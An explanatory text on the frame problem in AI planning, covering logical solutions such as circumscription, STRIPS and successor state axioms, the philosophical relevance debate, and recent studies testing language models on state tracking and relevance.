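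In the river-crossing puzzle, a program could use circumscription to conclude that there is no bridge and no helicopter. But the puzzle doesn't mention oars either, so a solver could object that the same reasoning rules them out too. McCarthy therefore includes a piece of common knowledge, that a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it. The program then circumscribes the things that might prevent it. If the facts do not imply a leak, a lack of oars or any other obstacle, the program concludes that there is none and that the boat can be used. This requires the program's language to treat "something wrong with the boat" as a kind of thing that can exist, which McCarthy expected some philosophers to dislike.

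McCarthy wrote that someone solving a puzzle can treat the result of circumscription as a valid inference, but someone facing a real river should treat it only as a hypothesis. His 1972 memo makes the same contrast. A man whom the missionaries ask for advice on a real riverbank would want to know whether there is a bridge, while someone reading the puzzle would think that question was against the spirit of the game.

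The 2003 paper explains why the reader can be confident that there is no bridge: "If there were a bridge, it should have been mentioned." A puzzle is supposed to include everything that matters, just as an airline is supposed to list all its flights, but nobody has promised a complete description of a real river. McCarthy suggested that a program could act immediately on a plan it had reached by circumscription, or be more cautious and look for more facts first. A classical planner always assumes, like the puzzle reader, that anything unmentioned is absent, because nothing in the description it is given marks the absence of a bridge as a guess.

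Some of McCarthy's contemporaries proposed using probabilities instead, so that a bridge would be unlikely but not impossible. McCarthy replied that people settle on the normal reading, with no bridge and no sea monster, before they consider such possibilities, and usually don't include them among the cases they might assign probabilities to. Amarel's representation also leaves them out. None of its 32 states contains a bridge, so a program that spread probabilities over all of them could not give a bridge any probability.

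## What is the frame problem, and how was it solved?

A classical planner assumes that a fact stays the same unless a listed effect changes it. People take this for granted, but a program that reasons in logic can't use the assumption until someone writes it down, because it doesn't follow from a description of what actions do. The *frame problem* is how to state what an action changes without stating everything it leaves unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969, and philosophers later gave the same name to a broader question about how a mind decides what is relevant.

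### Painting and moving

McCarthy and Hayes worked in the *situation calculus*, a way of describing change in first-order logic. In its modern notation, S<sub>0</sub> is the starting situation and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Each fluent takes a situation as an argument, so we can write that Ann is not holding the book in s but is holding it in do(take(book, study), s).

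An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses two rules:

- After paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After move(x, p), object x is at place p.

Object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. From the two rules, we can prove that A is now in the garden, but not that it is still blue. A conclusion follows logically only if it is true in every case that fits the premises. The two rules also fit a world where moving an object turns it green, and in that world A is blue after the painting but green after the move.

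To exclude such worlds, we can add two *frame axioms*:

- If x has colour c before move(x, p), it has colour c afterwards.
- If x is at place p before paint(x, c), it is at place p afterwards.

The first gives the missing conclusion that A is blue in the garden. We need the second only to say where A is between the painting and the move.

McCarthy and Hayes encountered the frame problem when they tried to prove that someone can start a conversation by looking up a telephone number and dialling it, as Schubert (1990) recounts in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*. They assumed that the caller had a telephone and a phone book, and that the other person was at home. The proof still failed, because their axioms did not rule out that looking up a number makes the telephone disappear. They added a statement that the caller's possessions and the other person's location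 do not change, but they disliked having to do this and saw that longer plans would need many more such statements.

We can count frame axioms on a grid with a row for each action and a column for each fluent. With 20 actions and 50 fluents, the grid has 1,000 squares. If every action changes three fluents, 60 squares need an effect axiom and the other 940 need a frame axiom. *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (Soutchanski, 2025) gives a worst case of two frame axioms per square, or 2,000 here, because "stays true" and "stays false" can need separate axioms. Even at one per square, a twenty-first action that changes three fluents requires another 47 frame axioms.

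The author has to think of every frame axiom, and the program has to search among them for the few that matter. Most of them are also absurd to write. For example, Brachman and Levesque (2003) point out in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that neither making linguini nor electing a new prime minister of Canada changes an object's colour.

### Leaving the rest alone

The word "frame" comes from a remedy that McCarthy and Hayes themselves proposed, which was to attach a set of fluents to a "frame", describe each action by the fluents it changes, and presume that the others stay the same. STRIPS put much the same idea into practice a year later with its add and delete lists. A fact on neither list stays as it was, a rule researchers now call the *STRIPS assumption*.

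In the painting example, the program replaces "A is red" with "A is blue", then "A is in the house" with "A is in the garden". It never checks whether moving affects colour. With 20 operators that make three changes each, an author describes 60 changes and leaves out the other 940 pairs of operator and fact, where nothing changes.

Fikes and Nilsson called this updating step "extra-logical" because ordinary program code, not the theorem prover, produced the next state. The shortcut also saved computing time. Drew McDermott, a planning researcher, later named it the "sleeping dog" strategy, after the proverb "let sleeping dogs lie", because the program changes only the facts it has to and leaves the rest alone.

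This shortcut was enough for many planning programs. Logicians kept looking for another solution because the shortcut normally works on a list of simple facts, which cannot express partial knowledge. Brachman and Levesque add that a solution within logic exposes the assumptions behind a conclusion that something has not changed. In STRIPS, those assumptions are in the program's code rather than among the statements about the world.

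### The Yale shooting problem

A single default rule can replace 940 frame axioms by stating that an action does not change a fact unless there is evidence that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express such a rule because nobody can list its exceptions in advance. Moving an object normally does not change its colour, but moving it into a pot of paint does. Researchers therefore turned to non-monotonic logics such as circumscription.

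In McCarthy's version, a fact is "abnormal" with respect to an event if the event stops it from being true. By a general axiom, a fact that holds before an event still holds afterward unless it is abnormal with respect to that event. McCarthy applied circumscription to abnormality so that a program would assume only the exceptions that the other axioms require.

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this on a very small story, which became known as the Yale shooting problem after their university. It has four axioms:

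1. A certain person is alive in S<sub>0</sub>.
2. After a "load" event, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when a "shoot" event happens, the person is dead afterwards, and being alive is abnormal with respect to that event.
4. Normal facts persist.

Someone loads the gun, waits for a while and then shoots another person. No axiom mentions any effect of waiting, so the gun should still be loaded and the victim should die. But the axioms also allow a different outcome.

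| Situation | Intended story | Unwanted story |
|---|---|---|
| S<sub>0</sub>, the start | Alive | Alive |
| S<sub>1</sub>, after loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| S<sub>2</sub>, after waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| S<sub>3</sub>, after shooting | Dead | Alive |
| The one abnormality | Being alive does not survive the shooting | Being loaded does not survive the waiting |

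In the unwanted story, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. This is strange, but it is only one exception, and the intended story has one too. Every story has at least one, because axiom 3 makes the shooting an exception if the gun stays loaded until the shot, and the waiting is an exception if it doesn't.

Circumscription rejects a story only if another story lacks at least one of its exceptions and adds none. These two stories have one exception each, and the exceptions differ, so circumscription keeps both. A program may then conclude only what is true in both stories. It can prove that the person is alive after the wait, but it can prove only that the person is either alive or dead at the end.

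Hanks and McDermott explain how the second story arises by building it backwards. If we start at the end and assume that nothing unusual happened at the shooting, then the person survived, so the gun must have been unloaded when it was fired. It was loaded before the wait, so something unusual must have happened during the wait. When we build the story forwards, we assume at each step that nothing unusual has happened yet, and the first exception we meet is the shooting.

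Hanks and McDermott got the same two stories from two other formal systems, Reiter's default logic and one that McDermott had helped to design, so the problem was not specific to circumscription. In this case, people prefer the story in which exceptions come as late as possible. Yoav Shoham, who had named this criterion *chronological minimality*, built a logic around it, and Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription to take the order of events into account. Hanks and McDermott were not satisfied, because in both cases someone had to know the right answer first and then choose a criterion that produced it. They also doubted that the criterion was always right. If several years had passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to think that the gun was no longer loaded.

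The Yale example showed that a simple, all-purpose default is not enough to solve the frame problem, but it did not rule out default reasoning in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, several adequate solutions now exist, and the technical problem is "more-or-less solved".

Schubert points out another way defaults can go wrong. A robot drops a cup, and nobody knows whether the cup is fragile. If it is, it will break. A program that minimises abnormality picks the outcome in which nothing unusual happens, so it concludes that the cup didn't break and therefore wasn't fragile, even though it has no evidence for either conclusion.

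### Asking what could have changed a fact

Schubert's own approach, which developed a proposal by Andrew Haas, needs no defaults. In one example, a man, a robot and a cat are in a room. The man walks from one place to another, and the robot picks up a box with the cat inside and carries it across the room. The doormat could have changed colour only if the man or the robot had painted or dyed it. Neither did, so it is the same colour as before, and reaching this conclusion requires no axiom about how walking affects doormats.

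Schubert's *explanation closure axioms* each list the actions that can produce a certain change. For example, if a robot stops holding an object, it must have put the object down or dropped it. If the robot walks to another room while holding a box, this axiom can be used to prove that it still holds the box afterward. If it didn't, its action must have been putting the box down or dropping it, but its action was walking, which is neither. The proof uses ordinary logic, and it works because few actions change any given fluent, even though each action leaves most fluents unchanged.

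Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, turned this kind of reasoning into a recipe. Soutchanski goes through it for the colour of an object:

1. Write the effects as a statement about any action a: if a is paint(x, c), then x has colour c afterwards.
2. Assume that nothing else affects colour. If x had colour c before a and does not have it afterwards, then a must have been painting x a different colour.
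3. Combine the two statements into one: x has colour c after a if and only if a is paint(x, c), or x already had colour c and a does not paint it a different colour.

The result is a *successor state axiom*. For any fluent F, it has this form:

F holds in do(a, s) if and only if a makes F true in s, or F holds in s and a does not make F false.

Now suppose A is blue and a is move(A, garden). Moving is not painting, so the second half of the colour axiom applies and A stays blue. The axiom covers moving without mentioning it, because a can stand for any action. The program still needs a statement that "move" and "paint" name different actions. With 20 action names there are 190 such pairs, but the statements all follow one pattern.

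With one axiom per fluent, the example needs 50 successor state axioms instead of 940 frame axioms. The 50 also include the 60 effects, so they replace all 1,000 original axioms about what actions do and don't change. They are short because, on average, only 1.2 actions affect each fluent. Preconditions take another 20 axioms, one for each action.

The transition rule for STRIPS operators, s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a), is a successor state axiom written with lists. A fact p is in the new state if and only if p is on the add list of a, or p was in s and is not on the delete list of a. In the grid, a STRIPS operator fills in a row, listing everything that one action changes, while a successor state axiom fills in a column, listing everything that changes one fluent. Both leave out the 940 empty squares. Schubert had already proved that, given suitable explanation closure axioms, the sleeping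 dog strategy is valid reasoning in ordinary logic, although many researchers had thought it was a trick that logic could not justify.

Successor state axioms can also be used with an incomplete description of the initial state. In one of Soutchanski's examples, something is on block D, but the description does not identify it.

The subtitle of Reiter's paper includes the phrase "a simple solution (sometimes)". Soutchanski explains that the "sometimes" is there because the method applies only to actions that happen one at a time, have definite outcomes and take no particular length of time. Flipping a coin makes "heads" or "tails" true, but nobody can write a condition that determines which, so the method fails at its first step.

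### What the short description takes for granted

The second step of Reiter's recipe is an assumption that the author has listed everything that can change the fluent. Brachman and Levesque use the fluent "broken" as an example. An object is broken after an action if and only if one of three things is true:

- The action was dropping the object, and the object is fragile.
- The action was exploding a bomb near the object.
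- The object was already broken, and the action was not repairing it.

It follows that talking on the phone breaks nothing, the kind of conclusion that used to need a frame axiom. But suppose the author later adds an action for hitting an object with a hammer and forgets to change the axiom for "broken". The completeness assumption then leads to the false prediction that hitting a vase with a hammer leaves it whole. With the original effect axioms alone, a program could not have predicted what the hammer does to the vase.

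The list of causes has to include events that the planner does not bring about. In *Progression and Regression Using Sensors*, De Giacomo and Levesque describe a robot that opens a door. It can safely conclude that the door will stay open until it closes the door itself, but only if it is alone in the building. They attach this condition to the successor state axiom and let the robot use a sensor whenever it is in front of the door. A security robot that closes a door and later finds it open can then infer that someone else is in the building. The axiom no longer assumes that the list of causes is always complete, but whoever writes it still has to know when the list is complete.

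The frame problem concerns how to describe what actions leave unchanged, not which means a planner can find to reach a goal. If one author writes all 940 frame axioms and another writes 50 successor state axioms for the same actions and effects, the same plans work under both descriptions. Without either set of axioms, a planner in logic would find fewer plans. It could not prove that Ann's three-step trip to the study succeeds, because nothing would rule out the book vanishing while she walks there. Solving the frame problem lets the planner find the plans that its listed actions and effects allow.

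The standard solutions are brief because they assume the list of causes is complete, which is a drawback when a cause is missing. Suppose the description of Ann's study, with its motion sensor, now has a predicate "lit" but mentions only a switch as a way to light a room. The effect axioms alone leave open whether walking in lights the room, while the successor state axiom for "lit" implies that it does not. As with the unrecorded kitchen door, a planner that requires proof misses the plan either way. A planner that can try unproven plans has a reason to try this one under the effect axioms alone, but not once the successor state axiom is added. Someone writing out all the frame axioms would at least have had to write "walking into a room does not change whether it is lit", and might have noticed the mistake.

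### Indirect effects and endless preconditions

A robot takes a cup containing a spoon out of a cupboard. If the operator mentions only the cup, the STRIPS assumption leaves the spoon in the cupboard. The programmer could add the spoon to the operator's lists, but next time the cup might hold a teabag or a key. It would be better to write one general constraint, that whatever is in a cup is where the cup is, and let the program work out the rest. The *ramification problem* is how to account for the indirect effects of actions without listing them for each action separately. It complicates any answer to the frame problem, because some facts that an action's description does not mention must change. In Schubert's example, moving the bottom object in a stack also moves the top one, but a program may need many steps of inference to work this out.

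Fikes and Nilsson proposed a partial solution in 1970. They divided predicates into primitive ones, such as an object's location, and derived ones, such as two boxes being next to each other. STRIPS was to store every derived fact with the primitive facts that supported it. When pushing a box deleted its old location, the program would also delete the record that it was next to another box. This removed outdated facts, provided that the primitive predicates were well chosen.

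In Reiter's method, the person writing the effect axioms works out all the indirect effects beforehand and includes them, which Soutchanski calls a strong assumption. McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, found a way to handle a restricted class of constraints, and noted that a constraint can imply extra preconditions as well as indirect effects. For example, the constraint that a stand holds only one book does not determine whether putting a second book on it pushes the first one off or is impossible.

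Indirect effects matter in planning because people often use them deliberately. One way to get a spoon to the table is to carry the cup it is in, but a planner won't find this plan if its description lacks the constraint that a cup's contents move with the cup. If the robot's gripper is also too clumsy to pick up a spoon, the planner will find no plan at all, even though the robot could easily carry the cup.

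Preconditions raise a similar difficulty, called the *qualification problem*, which is that nobody can list every condition an action needs in order to succeed. Looking up a phone number and dialling it fails if someone has torn out the page, if the entry is wrong or if the line is dead, and the list could go on indefinitely. McCarthy's rowboat, which might leak or have no oars, is another example.

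The usual remedy is again to assume that a list of conditions is complete. In Soutchanski's blocks world, a robot can move a block to the table only if nothing is on top of the block and it is not already on the table. A program can sometimes use these necessary conditions alone to prove that a move is impossible, but never to prove that one is possible. Soutchanski therefore ignores all the "minor" qualifications and assumes that the listed conditions are sufficient as well as necessary.

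If the author leaves out an effect, the planner can miss an available option, such as moving the spoon by moving the cup. This mistake can go unnoticed for as long as the planner is in use, because nobody tries a plan that the planner never proposes. Leaving out a precondition can make the planner rely on an option that isn't available, such as a phone call on a dead line, but that mistake comes to light as soon as someone tries the plan.

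## Why could the missing actions and facts not all be written in?

Once somebody notices a missing action or effect, they can add it. For example, one more constraint, stating that a cup's contents move with the cup, lets the planner fetch the spoon. The SRI group added PUSHTHRU to Shakey's planner in much the same way. In a warehouse, where people control what comes in, such repairs may be enough.

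The Cyc project, which began in Texas in 1984, tried to write down enough facts to cover everyday life. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (Gryz, 2013) describes how up to 30 people at a time went through newspaper articles, advertisements and encyclopedia entries sentence by sentence. They wrote down what a reader must already know to understand each one, such as that water flows downhill and that nobody can walk through a closed door. The plan was to enter about 100 million of these assertions by hand. After six years the database held just over one million, and at that rate the rest would have taken about 600 more years.

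More staff could have entered the information faster, but somebody still had to decide what was worth entering. Gryz points out that stored facts are useless to a machine that has no way of applying them.

### The chair and the bananas

Rodney Brooks, who had criticised Shakey's specially prepared rooms, made a similar complaint about the written descriptions. His example is a version of the monkey and bananas problem. A hungry person sits on a chair in a room where bananas hang from the ceiling, just out of reach. The planner gets two facts about the chair, that a person can sit on it and can stand on it, and soon finds a plan for reaching the bananas.

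Both facts are true, but chairs also differ in size, shape, strength and material. The researcher has left all that out because reaching the bananas only requires something to stand on. Brooks thought this selection was the hard part of the problem. A young child can look at a photograph of the room and suggest standing on the chair. The planner starts only after somebody has turned the scene into "person", "chair" and "bananas", and then it only has to search. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study of Brooks's ideas, quotes his description of what remains as "a simple closed system once again".

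A longer entry for the chair doesn't answer this objection. Brooks pointed out that deciding whether the bananas are rotten would need a different description, in which their colour might matter more than their height. An author who adds colour, or the strength of the chair, has some task in mind and so has again picked out what matters before the program starts. McCarthy had said much the same about Amarel's 32 states. Some writers go further and argue that no algorithm could list all the uses of an object.

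One defence is that every science leaves out some details. A physicist who calculates how long a ball takes to fall ignores its colour, and nobody objects. On this view, planning researchers could start from a simplified description and leave vision researchers to work out how a machine would produce one.

Brooks's first answer was that a robot's sensors do not divide up the world as human senses do, so a planner built around a human description may not work with what the sensors supply. His second was that the human description is based on introspection, which is a poor guide to what the brain uses. Most people, for instance, never notice that they have a large blind spot. "Person, chair, bananas" may be just how people describe the scene to each other.

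These answers are stronger against the planner as a theory of intelligence than against the planner as a tool. The physicist never claimed that the equations determined which properties to ignore, and the answers have little force against an author who makes no such claim for a planner. But anyone who hopes to reach general-purpose planning by lengthening the list needs something other than the author to make that choice. Programs can now produce a plan from a photograph, so the vision researchers did eventually supply their part, although they did it by training networks on huge numbers of examples rather than by writing longer entries for chairs.

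Brooks built robots that reacted to their sensors without consulting a central description of the world. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but thought there was a limit to what a creature without concepts could do. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, doubted that the robots worked without representation and thought their real novelty was the lack of central control. Either way, an engineer had still chosen which signals each robot responded to.

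### Three robots and a time bomb

Even if somebody finished the list, the program would still have to find the right entries in time to act on them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates this difficulty in *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about three robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a room that also contains a time bomb.

- R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but has not worked out that the bomb will come along.
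- R1D1, the "robot-deducer", works out the side effects of its plan before acting. It has just proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off.
- R2D1 sorts the implications of its plan into relevant and irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room adding thousands of items to its list of things to ignore, and the bomb goes off again.

R1's trouble is the ramification problem, and one constraint about what moves with a wagon would fix it. R1D1 has that constraint and a great many others, and working through them delays it. R2D1 does no better, because it has to consider each implication before labeling it irrelevant.

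More accurate knowledge would not help R1D1. Dennett imagines that it knows the exact probability of every outcome: 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. R1D1 would still have to find the probability about the bomb among all the others.

People do this all the time without noticing. Dennett says that to make a turkey sandwich at midnight, you have to know that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, that a slice of bread is smaller than Mount Everest, and trillions of other things, and you plainly don't go through them one by one. The philosophers' version of the frame problem is the question of how anyone does it. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can think and act in ways sensitive to what is relevant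 in context.

### Why more entries make it worse

The difficulty of finding what is relevant is easy to miss with a short list, because its author has already left out nearly everything irrelevant. The three-block world contains no facts about wall colours or elephants for the program to consider. Each entry added for one task is another that the program must pass over in all its other tasks.

STRIPS used means-ends analysis to select relevant actions, meaning those that help towards the goal or towards a precondition of another helpful action. This narrows the choice quickly when there are seven operators, but when there are thousands, far more of them will count as relevant. Ten useful-looking actions at every step give a million possible sequences of six steps, and a hundred give a trillion. Planners avoid trying them all by using rules of thumb, which are in effect guesses about which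 actions are relevant.

Side effects are harder, because whether one fact matters can depend on others. In Gryz's variations on the bomb story, it would not matter that the bomb was on the wagon if the battery were on the floor. If the air outside the room were −100 °C, cold enough to freeze the bomb, the robot could safely pull the wagon out, so safety would depend on a temperature it had never needed to consider. A program therefore can't judge its facts one at a time. Cyc's first million assertions form about 500 billion pairs, and ten times as many assertions would form a hundred times as many pairs.

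Adding entries about what to ignore doesn't work either, at least in ordinary logic. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who pointed out that every axiom permits new conclusions and none removes any. A program with axioms about relevance still derives all the useless theorems, along with the conclusion that they are useless. In non-monotonic logics such as circumscription, a new axiom can remove conclusions, but somebody still has to specify what counts as abnormal.

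Minsky and Roger Schank instead tried storing typical situations, which Minsky called frames and Schank called scripts. A robot with a script for eating in a restaurant would attend to what usually matters there and take the rest for granted. Dennett grants that such programs often behave sensibly. But when events depart from the script, they carry on like insects misled by instinct until a designer adds a provision for that case, which lengthens a list of situations instead of a list of facts.

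### Anything could be relevant

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought no such list could be long enough, because nothing limits in advance what may be relevant to a decision. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, contrasts thinking with reflexes. If an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, even if you are certain the friend would never hurt you. The reflex is "encapsulated", meaning it has no access to most of what you know. Your choice of a chess move, by contrast, can depend on whether you want to win and on what you believe your opponent believes.

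Fodor likens this kind of thinking to scientific discovery, which also combines information from areas that seem to have little in common. He dismisses scripts, frames and special-purpose heuristics as "jumped-up habits". By his definition, a classical planner is also encapsulated, because it can use only its own description, however long that is.

Fodor also questioned the assumption that keeps STRIPS operators short, which is that most things stay the same when something happens. His example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a made-up property called being a *fridgeon*. A particle is a fridgeon whenever Fodor's fridge is switched on, so switching the fridge off changes every particle in the universe.

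A single rule can describe this change, so the logical solutions can handle the example. But it shows that "most things stay the same" is true only in a suitable vocabulary, and nobody has stated the principle for deciding which vocabularies are suitable.

Gryz replies that invented properties are unnecessary. The location of an elementary particle is a natural property that changes even more often, and people leave it out of their plans because it is irrelevant to anything they do. If Gryz is right, the fridgeon is one more case of Dennett's problem. The fridgeon still matters to anyone who wants to lengthen the list automatically, because a program free to add its own predicates would need a reason not to add "fridgeon".

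Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, objected to the idea of rules for relevance. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, the relevant result may be that it can now fill the cup, if it is making tea, or that it can now wipe the shelf underneath, if it is cleaning the cupboard. An author could write a rule for each context, but the robot would also have to recognise which context it was in. To do that, it would have to pick out the features that distinguish the two, and those features depend on a wider context still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Dreyfus calling this "a regress of contexts".

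The regress defeats the classical approach only if it never ends. Classical researchers can expect it to end, and point to programs that work. Their critics answer that those programs play chess or move blocks, domains in which somebody fixed the relevant facts beforehand. Dreyfus concluded that the frame problem came from the mistaken view that people act by reasoning over stored facts. He thought most of what they do relies on skill and on having a body. He had some sympathy with Brooks's work on robots but thought that the robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem".

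### How much does a working robot have to solve?

With McDermott's sleeping dog strategy, updating takes little computation however many facts there are, because the program leaves most of them alone. A robot that follows it doesn't try to prove things about the walls. But R1 in effect followed the same strategy when it left "the bomb is in the room" unchanged.

McDermott pointed out that people miss consequences too, as any novice chess player knows. Dennett agrees, noting that people who plan how to move a piano still run into obstacles they could have foreseen. They cope by remembering other people's mistakes and checking their progress as they go. Reasoning within limits of time and memory is called *bounded rationality*, and by that standard a robot is allowed to stop thinking early and sometimes be wrong.

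Fodor answered that the robot still needs some way to decide when to stop, which was the original question. He called it "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Both sides seem right. An engineer can accept a robot that errs about as often as a person does, but saying that people are also limited does not explain how they usually stop at the right point.

Fast retrieval leaves the same gap. A search engine takes a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but somebody has to think of searching for the two together. This example comes from Murray Shanahan's entry on the frame problem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The entry separates several questions that go by that name.

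| Version | Question | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | How can a description give an action's effects without listing everything the action leaves alone? | More or less solved |
| Computational | How can a program work out an action's effects without going through everything the action leaves alone? | Most symbolic programs use some form of the sleeping dog strategy |
| Epistemological | How can a set of stored sentences capture what is relevant, if that depends on context and anything might matter? | Still open for those who think the mind works on such sentences |

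Reiter's successor state axioms belong in the first row. With them, R1D1 could prove very quickly that the walls keep their colour, but it would still have no reason to leave the walls out of its calculations.

### Language models

A language model is a network whose numerical weights are set by training on text, so it has no written list of facts for an author to extend. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a mechanism called *attention*, which updates the network's encoding of each word with information from other words, weighted by their relevance in context. This lets a model connect "it" with "the class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". Nobody writes rules of relevance for the model, so Dreyfus's argument against such rules does not directly apply. Experiments are needed to determine how well models handle relevance.

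Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test this directly. The prompt casts the model as a city guide and gives it ten facts about the city, including that a car has broken down in the street, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, trains are running late and mimosa is in bloom in a park. The model has to say which facts affect a visitor's route to the library and which it can ignore, then adjust the route for roadworks, a closed path near a café and an extra trip by train to a museum. The test was *zero-shot*, meaning the prompt included no worked examples.

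Oka ran the prompt five times on each of 13 models, counting a compressed version of one model separately, and marked the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The nine small open models averaged between 0 and 28.

This is a weak test. GPT-4o did all the marking, including that of its own answers, and no humans marked or took the test for comparison. The prompt includes no map, so nobody can say which route is correct. Worse, Oka had already reduced the city to ten facts, including the news about the roadworks, and put them all in the prompt. Ten facts are few enough that even R2D1 could have sorted them in time. A better test would place the important fact among thousands of others, or require the model to identify it unprompted.

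Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, looked at the narrower skill of keeping track of what actions change. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 problems from planning domains such as the blocks world, some with as many as 19 actions in a row, and asked whether an action was possible or what was true at the end. They relate the typical mistakes to three classical problems:

- **Frame problem:** the model changed facts that had nothing to do with the action, or failed to change facts that did.
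- **Ramification problem:** after moving the top block of a pile to the table, the model recorded that this block was clear, but not that the block it had been standing on was now clear too.
- **Qualification problem:** the model overlooked that an action's preconditions were met, or invented extra ones and so ruled out actions that were possible. GPT-4o-mini was especially prone to inventing them.

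The resemblance is looser than these headings suggest, because classical authors struggled to write a complete description, whereas these models failed to apply one reliably. Wu and Liu's own method puts each action's preconditions and effects into the prompt, and a STRIPS program with the same information would make none of these mistakes. In the blocks world described earlier, for example, "the block underneath is clear" is an entry on the add list of unstack.

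Wu and Liu's method has the model update the state after each action in a separate request. This often improved accuracy. On questions about effects in a domain called Mystery, GPT-4o rose from 45.5% to 91.3%, although on one type of question in another domain it fell from 80% to 53.3%. Wu and Liu did not count how often each type of mistake occurred, and they acknowledge that the domains are toy ones. Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

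Even perfect scores would not show how a model determines what is relevant. Millière and Buckner distinguish *performance*, how well a system does on a task, from *competence*, the underlying ability. A model can perform well without that ability, for instance because the test questions were in its training data. Some models that solve advanced mathematics problems have given wrong answers to variations of the question "Is a kilogram of metal heavier than a kilogram of feathers?"

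We also can't rely on what a model writes about its own reasoning. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the steps a model writes out before its answer can be invalid even when the answer is correct. In Oka's test, models earned marks for explaining their choices clearly, but a model's explanation of why the mimosa doesn't matter may have little to do with how it decided to leave the mimosa out.

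Millière and Buckner recommend controlled experiments with new material and research on what happens inside the network. In "The keys to the cabinet are", for example, the verb has to agree with "keys", not the nearer word "cabinet". When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, the model got worse at making verbs agree, which is good evidence that it had been using that information. This explains how a model handles one small question of relevance, but explaining how it would notice a bomb on a wagon is much harder.

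Philosophers disagree about how much depends on such explanations. Cappelen and Dever argued in 2025 that if a model consistently does what we would ordinarily call answering a question, we are justified in saying that it answers questions, as we are with people. Miracchi's *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research* (2020) had taken nearly the opposite view, that a computation responds only to the form of its symbols, while an intelligent agent responds to what things mean. For example, someone who knows to take a gift to a colleague's dinner can recognise the invitation in any wording, and knows that wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child would all do.

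Miracchi expected formal processing to reproduce this flexibility only in restricted settings. Language models now handle invitations in almost any wording, which counts against that prediction but doesn't refute the claim that they do so differently from people.

Dennett uses the term "cognitive wheel" for a design that may work well but is nothing like what living things do, because wheels are an excellent invention that no large animal has. A language model that reliably noticed the bomb might be a cognitive wheel, and that wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted the battery out of the room. Someone who had to predict whether the model would notice a different danger in a room where nobody had tested it would have more need to know how it worked.

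## Can a planner with a fixed list of actions still surprise its author?

Someone who writes a list of actions seldom knows every plan it allows. The three-block world is an exception, because anyone can work out its 22 states on paper. With a larger description, the author has to run the planner to find out what the plans are. The planner also adds steps and conditions that aren't in the goal, and these make up most of the plan.

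### Working back from the goal

GPS and STRIPS turned unmet preconditions into new goals through means-ends analysis. A related operation, *regression*, starts from a set of facts that should hold after an action and works out what must hold before it. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, give the rule for STRIPS. If action a deletes none of the facts in G, then

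R(G, a) = (G − add(a)) ∪ pre(a).

In other words, the planner crosses out what the action supplies and writes in what the action needs. In the Sussman anomaly, C starts on A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Working back from that goal gives this table:

| Going back through | What must hold beforehand |
|---|---|
| (The goal itself) | A is on B; B is on C |
| Stack A on B | B is on C; B is clear; the hand holds A |
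| Pick up A | B is on C; A is on the table; A and B are clear; the hand is empty |
| Stack B on C | A is on the table; A and C are clear; the hand holds B |
| Pick up B | A and B are on the table; all three blocks are clear; the hand is empty |
| Put down C | A and B are on the table; A and B are clear; the hand holds C |
| Unstack C from A | C is on A; A and B are on the table; B and C are clear; the hand is empty |

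The last row is the starting state, and reading the steps from the bottom up gives the six-step plan from earlier. The plan requires the hand to hold C at one point, although the person who set the goal asked only for A on B and B on C.

Some of these subgoals are specific to one plan, but others are unavoidable. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2004) defines a *landmark* as a fact that must hold at some point in every plan for the task. In this puzzle, A being clear is a landmark, because A can only get onto B from the hand, and the hand can only pick up A when nothing is on top of it. Landmarks usually arise this way, from a precondition shared by every way of reaching some later landmark.

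Deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, so Hoffmann and colleagues used a faster, approximate method and gave the resulting landmarks to ordinary planners as intermediate goals. Across eight domains, this consistently sped up two versions of a planner called FF, sometimes dramatically, and sped up another planner, LPG, in about half of the domains. The plans were usually slightly longer.

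Landmarks depend on the list of actions. With the original four operators, the hand must hold C at some point, because unstacking is the only way to get C off A. Once the author adds the topple operator, the planner can knock C off instead, and holding C is no longer a landmark. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will always topple C. If toppling also cracks a block, C ends up cracked. The author wrote the operator, its effect and the goal, but may still not have expected them to combine this way.

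### The full disk

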